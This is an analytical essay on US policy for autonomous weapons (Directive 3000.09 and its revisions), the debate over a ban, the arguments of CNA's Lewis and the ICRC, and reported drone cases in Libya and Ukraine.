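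One of the most common misconceptions is that US policy requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase never appears in the policy. The policy also does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

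"Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile over open water can't deliberate the way a drone crew above a town can. But the vagueness also leaves outsiders with no fixed standard for showing that a weapon falls short.

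Other governments' wording is hardly more precise, and it is a better guide to which governments they side with than to what their soldiers must do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. British doctrine uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control".

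The more useful rules come later in the directive. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Testers must try it against an enemy actively working to defeat it, and its controls must show operators what it will do and how to switch it off. The munition in the radar example stayed within its box and its 90 minutes, so the rule on time and area would not have helped the families.

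### How the Pentagon's review works

In a more demanding check, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and a completed legal review. If developers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or expected targets, it must go through both reviews again.

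Many weapons do not require review by these officials. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military needs. The Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces a legislative provision under which Congress would be notified of any waiver within 30 days.

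Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. They attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. If the crew in the example had located one radar and timed the flight so that the seeker would probably find only that one, it would have been using the munition semi-autonomously. Sending the same munition to search for any radar of that model makes it an autonomous weapon. Commanders need specific approval to switch from semi-autonomous to autonomous use.

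Even a properly selected group of targets can scatter before an attack. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have dispersed to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then find and attack each one based on the original human choice.

### Broyles's question about a Chinese ship

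Broyles questioned the use of "unmanned" and "autonomous" to describe China's drone carrier in the 3 June 2022 episode, which also covered the planned revision of the directive. The notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast AI with AI* don't include his reasons.

A rule written for "unmanned" ships would cover a ship that a captain ashore steers by remote control. It would also cover a ship that steers itself across an ocean but carries no weapons, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to that ship. It would miss a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard whose gun can pick out and shoot down missiles by itself, even though that gun is an autonomous weapon.

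The Pentagon changed its own wording seven months later. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied to weapons on "manned and unmanned platforms". The 2023 text refers instead to armed platforms that are "remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", which at least makes clear that a vehicle with nobody aboard may still have a human operator. There is no sign that the podcast influenced the change.

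Human Rights Watch (2023) also noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon refers only to an "operator", while the old one referred to a "human operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the omission makes little difference. Without that entry, the new wording might let a second machine count as the operator.

Broyles and Ilachinski discussed the revised directive on 10 February 2023, sixteen days after it took effect. Their guests, Kristen Fletcher and Marina Lesse of the Naval Postgraduate School, worked on maritime law and autonomous systems. According to CNA's *Up, Up, and Autonomy!*, the conversation covered the directive and the "high-altitude balloon incident", evidently the Chinese balloon that a US fighter had shot down that month. The notes don't describe the changes to the directive.

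The Defense Department's updated directive on autonomous weapons changed fairly little. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart for the senior review and a working group to support it, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. In the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the directive's core as unchanged. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the update clarified the rules without substantially changing them, and approved of it. Human Rights Watch agreed that the policy had not radically changed and considered it inadequate for that reason.

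### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 text stayed in force through 2025. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, no public reports of a new text had appeared, although the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it.

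Congress may be the first to define some of what "appropriate" human judgment requires. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the senior review into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The munition in the radar example would fail a strict requirement that operators be able to intervene. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the White House has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them.

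Much of the argument over the directive's update concerns software used long before a strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. That is too broad, because the 2023 text has testing rules for AI inside weapons, though it lacks comparable rules for AI that helps a headquarters decide what to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention.

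Military doctrine may be moving in the same direction. Sputnik's *Pentagon Allows AI a Greater Role in Future Military Target Selection* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet, relays a Western press report on a revision of US targeting doctrine. According to the article, people still initiate actions under the current rules, but the revision describes future systems in which AI would initiate them under human control. Sputnik is a poor source on the Pentagon, so the claim needs better confirmation.

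Even the wider CSIS definition would leave out a program that recommends a target to an officer who approves it after looking at it for a few seconds, because a person has intervened. Whether the officer exercised any judgment depends on how much time and information the rest of the process allowed, and a definition of autonomous weapons cannot guarantee either.

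## Calls for a ban and the defense-analysis reply

Supporters of a ban think some autonomous weapons would be unacceptable no matter how carefully a military staff planned their use. Human Rights Watch helped found Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to make that case, and the ICRC called for new treaty rules in 2021. Lewis gave the fullest reply on the podcast.

### The case for prohibition

The moral objection is that autonomous weapons take the decision to kill away from people. A soldier can see that the target is a person and may choose not to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints the ICRC's August 2021 statement to the GGE, in which the ICRC warned that this process risks replacing human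 decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Stop Killer Robots calls this digital dehumanisation.

This objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, so testing its accuracy can't resolve it. A gunner at least chooses where an artillery shell lands, although the shell has no information about its victims either. Most countries have already banned the anti-personnel mine, an older weapon that nobody aims at a particular person.

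Accountability is a more practical worry. A court can't try a drone for killing a prisoner, as it could try a soldier. Commanders are generally liable for crimes they ordered, or that they knew or should have known about and failed to stop. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that if a weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, there might be no one to convict, and legal immunities would prevent most victims from suing the army or the manufacturer.

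Campaigners also doubt that machines can reliably tell civilians from fighters. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his goats, and a wounded soldier may still be holding one. In a news article that Rešlová reprints, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a weapon that targets radar would not attack a child, because children don't carry powerful radars. A weapon that recognises images might mistake the same child for a soldier.

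Finally, these weapons could spread easily, because anyone with the software can copy it onto a thousand drones without needing pilots to fly them. At a major AI conference in July 2018, hundreds of organisations and thousands of individuals signed a pledge calling for a pre-emptive ban, according to Lewis's report for CNA.

### A total ban and the Red Cross proposal

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, described critics who wanted a "blanket ban" on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons. How much a ban would cover depends on how these weapons are defined. A broad definition would include Israel's Harpy and the guns that have defended warships for decades.

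The ICRC avoids much of this problem by proposing two prohibitions and a set of limits. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly, such as a drone that searches for soldiers. The limits would keep all other autonomous weapons away from civilians, so a radar-hunting munition could still fly over empty farmland but not over a town.

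Stop Killer Robots has since replaced its original demand with a similar combination. The objection that a treaty would disarm a ship's missile defences therefore applies mostly to a position the campaign no longer holds.

### The *Slaughterbots* films

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the short fictional film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, as the GGE first met. It made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, a company boss shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of the drones kill politicians, and later students who had shared a political video. Viewers never learn who sent the drones. The 2021 sequel shows more attacks on civilians and includes an appeal for viewers to support a treaty.

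The podcast's notes contain little about either film. CNA's entry for episode 1.5 mentions the first film only in the title, and its entry for episode 5.5 gives the sequel's subtitle, "if human: kill()", but not the plot or the hosts' opinion of it.

In his CNA report, Lewis responded to the first film. He took the film to be about a repressive government killing its own citizens. The law of war doesn't cover that, so a new protocol to the CCW wouldn't help. If the same attacks took place in a war, they would already be illegal, so a protocol would be unnecessary.

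The argument leaves out a treaty's possible effect on production. States outlawed the use of poison gas in war in 1925, yet they still negotiated a 1993 convention against making and stockpiling chemical weapons. The killers in the film wouldn't obey the law of war, but a production ban might make their drones harder to obtain. It is uncertain how much harder, because hobbyists can buy most of the parts, which is not true of nerve gas.

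### Four fears on episode 1.44

CNA (2018) dates the conversation between Broyles and Lewis to 24 August, the day CNA cleared Lewis's report for release. The show notes list the four fears in the same order as the report. The report is therefore a good guide to what Lewis argued in the conversation.

Lewis answered the fear that AI will destroy the world by distinguishing general AI, which could reason about almost anything, from the narrow AI that armies use for particular tasks. He thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all, and noted that the Go program AlphaGo would have to start from scratch if the board size changed. Later developments have weakened this reply more than his others. By May 2022, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast AI with AI*, Broyles and Ilachinski were discussing Gato, a single DeepMind program that could perform more than 600 tasks,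 and today's general-purpose models do far more. But the ICRC's case doesn't depend on general AI, because a drone can kill the wrong person without it.

In the notes, the second fear is that lethal autonomy is unethical. The matching chapter in Lewis's CNA report addresses a narrower question, whether it is unlawful under the Martens Clause. The clause, from an 1899 treaty, keeps people under the protection of humanity and "the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch had cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Lewis answered that polls are a poor source of law, since people once feared telephones and computers too. He gave more weight to informed public debate, and noted that UN General Assembly resolutions, especially unanimous ones, could be evidence of the public conscience.

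The Assembly has since passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, though not unanimously, and none declares the weapons unlawful. By that standard, the legal argument is stronger than it was in 2018 but still not conclusive. The moral objection doesn't depend on the legal argument, because a lawful weapon can still be immoral.

Lewis thought accountability for an autonomous weapon should work as it does for a cruise missile. Investigators would look at everyone from the operator up the chain of command, and whoever decided to use the weapon would be responsible for any fault they could have anticipated. But Human Rights Watch was worried about unforeseeable faults. Later in the same report, Lewis warns that some AI systems cannot be fully predicted and may change after testing, which would make such faults more common. He could reply that launching a weapon known to be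 unpredictable is itself reckless. If courts agreed, someone could be held responsible for many of these faults.

Having a person decide doesn't guarantee accountability either. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Lewis is most persuasive on telling civilians from fighters, because he recognizes that the difficulty varies by situation. A machine can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but may fail to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a local man armed for self-defense. Armed forces should therefore approve each weapon only for settings where it works. His ethical test was whether the machine puts civilians at no more risk than a human soldier would. Society accepts medicines with side effects on similar grounds. He added that if the machine proved safer, the law might even require armies to use it.

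The ICRC would agree about the missile and the airliner. But for weapons that target people, Lewis's test requires performance data from a kind of fighting where nobody has yet collected any, and the army that wants the weapon would usually be the one collecting it. Some users may skip the test. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), predicts that the earliest users will be forces willing to try unreliable weapons with little concern for bystanders.

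### The risks Lewis took more seriously

Lewis compared the debate to safety at the oil company BP, where a new chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. He thought diplomats were likewise focusing on lesser risks and giving too little attention to more likely accidents.

In operations, he wanted commanders to change their plans to account for a weapon's weaknesses. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had reduced civilian casualties partly by making difficult decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under fire. An autonomous weapon operating without a radio link creates another danger, because misunderstandings that people would normally sort out by radio may go uncorrected.

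Testing is difficult because standard methods assume that a system follows fixed rules. Training has to keep operators from trusting a system too little or too much. In Iraq in April 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and recommended shooting it down. The operator had information showing that it wasn't a missile but approved the attack, and the pilot died.

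Lewis pointed out that the Pentagon was already using AI to analyse drone video, while diplomats concentrated on autonomous weapons. He was particularly concerned about "signature strikes", in which US forces in Pakistan attacked unidentified people because their behaviour looked militant. He thought it would be ethically problematic and possibly illegal to choose targets this way using an algorithm that nobody can explain, without independent checks, and he wanted national policies to rule it out. His position is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that people can't understand, though he saw no need for a new treaty.

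Another CNA paper, *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, warns that declining to explore autonomous weapons would endanger US military dominance, and it recommends starting in lower-risk settings. Russian and Chinese planners can reason the same way, which is how arms races start. A treaty could in theory relieve all three countries of that pressure, but only if they trusted one another to keep it.

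### AI as protection for civilians

On 22 October 2021, after talking about a robot dog with a rifle on its back, Broyles and Ilachinski spent more than half the episode discussing a CNA study with Lewis. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) summarised the work that month, and the full version followed in February 2022. Ilachinski co-wrote the study. Broyles approved it as director of a CNA research program, which doesn't necessarily mean he agreed with every conclusion.

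*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) drew on about 2,000 incidents, mostly from US and allied operations. In about half the cases, soldiers had targeted civilians after mistaking them for fighters, whereas commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. More accurate bombs would not prevent deaths caused by this kind of mistake.

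They suggested starting with four uses of AI. Software could warn a crew when someone walks into the target area, when the scene has changed since planners estimated the likely harm, when the crew is no longer following the original vehicle, or when a red cross or another protective symbol is visible. In the Kabul strike, the crew mistook an aid worker for a suicide bomber and did not notice the family nearby, and a warning about the family might have made the crew pause.

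The data on past deaths are unusually good, but there is much less evidence about AI. Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgment, as they acknowledge, to match 33 kinds of AI with steps to protect civilians. They did not test whether any of the four warnings would have worked. Forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm by 20 percent within a year by changing their orders and tactics, without these AI tools.

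The study also can't show that autonomous weapons would be safer. All four warnings go to a person who can still hold fire, so a government could adopt them all and still ban autonomous weapons. Lewis and Ilachinski doubted that armies would make the effort, because they had seen none seek new equipment mainly to protect civilians.

### Brittleness and predictability

In a 2022 interview, Broyles described autonomy as "brittle", which bears directly on this dispute. CNA's summary of the interview only outlines his reasons. He said many people's end goal was general AI that could adapt as humans do, and he discussed the "edge cases" and "fat tails" that hold back self-driving vehicles. An edge case is a situation the designers didn't plan for, such as a traffic light on the back of a lorry. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a vehicle will keep meeting them, which engineers call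 a fat tail.

War makes the problem worse because the enemy creates edge cases on purpose. In a 2017 paper, before the podcast began, CNA had listed the Pentagon's failure to appreciate the "fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems" among four major gaps. A campaigner could use Broyles's point to argue for a ban, and Lewis could use it to argue for limiting each weapon to familiar conditions. Broyles was discussing how to make autonomy work and help troops trust it.

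According to CNA's *A.I. in the Sky*, he and Ilachinski discussed predictability and understandability in military AI with Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR, who had written *The Black Box, Unlocked*. They also discussed why definitions are so difficult to agree on. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can explain why it did it. A commander needs to know what a weapon will do before launching it, and if it makes a mistake, an investigator needs to know why. A drone might perform well in every test and then hit an ambulance for reasons the investigator can't explain.

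### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In June 2021 it seemed that an autonomous weapon might already have hunted people. The story came from a UN document, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), and the long report that accompanied it. The report describes an offensive that Libya's UN-backed government launched in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. In the passages that Rešlová reprints, the panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel added that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

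This describes the weapons' programming but doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target in any particular attack. The word "or" also leaves open which aircraft attacked whom. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text it refers to the troops' anti-aircraft missile systems. The headline of Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) nevertheless attributed to the UN the claim that such a drone had been in combat.

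The podcast was more careful. The notes to CNA's *Someday My 'Nets Will Code* add that "many other important details are missing", but don't list them. The obvious ones are which mode the drones were in, who launched them, what they hit and whether anyone had tried to surrender. An attempt to surrender would matter legally, because soldiers who are only retreating are still lawful targets.

Turkey denied the story. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites military sources who said that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but that AI had not selected the targets. Ismail Demir, Turkey's head of defence procurement, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability, but that people controlled the drone on its way to the target. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according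 to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. All of them had an interest in denying it, though STM had also had an interest in advertising how advanced its drone was.

The Kargu-2 was in Libya and may have attacked autonomously, but there is no public proof that it did, and later accounts have not settled the matter. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in combat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents Libya as one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets without direct human control, but dates the incident to 2021, the year of the UN report, instead of 2020.

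The case supports both sides. An untested weapon may have reached a civil war despite an arms embargo, as campaigners had feared. But UNIDIR points out that an autonomous drone looks like any other drone, so inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban that depended on the difference.

### LANIUS and the war in Ukraine

In December 2022 the show covered LANIUS, a small drone from the Israeli company Elbit that can carry explosives. The notes in CNA's *The Kwicker Man* (2022) compare it to the "slaughter bots", "except for autonomous targeting". OECD's *Elbit Systems Unveils AI-Powered Lanius Micro-Suicide Drone for Urban Warfare* (2022), an AI-generated summary, describes a drone that navigates, maps its surroundings and identifies targets by itself, and can supposedly tell fighters from civilians. The exception for autonomous targeting is important, but if software already finds the person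 and an operator only approves the attack, removing the operator may take little more than a software change.

Evidence from Ukraine is stronger than any from Libya, but it needs careful reading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Russia's Lancet drone uses an Nvidia computer to track targets, but tracking a target that a person has picked is different from choosing one. CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* goes further, claiming that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The drone attack near Bakhmut, where AI identified the targets, is a more specific example.

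In 2021 the ICRC could still say that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, away from civilians and under close supervision, and that its proposals fitted existing practice. The fighting at Bakhmut shows that this practice has begun to change, as campaigners predicted. It also makes the campaigners' task harder, because a ban would now require Ukraine to give up a weapon it is using against an invader.

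The war also challenges Lewis's safeguards, which rely on careful testing and training. He noted that an average US weapons program takes more than seven years to produce its first usable system, but drone makers in Ukraine change their designs far faster.

Nobody has shown whether these drones kill more or fewer civilians than piloted ones. Lewis had proposed comparing weapons using records of actual attacks. Analysts had done this in Afghanistan and found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. A similar comparison in Ukraine would require both armies to record whether a person or a program chose each target, and neither is known to publish such records.
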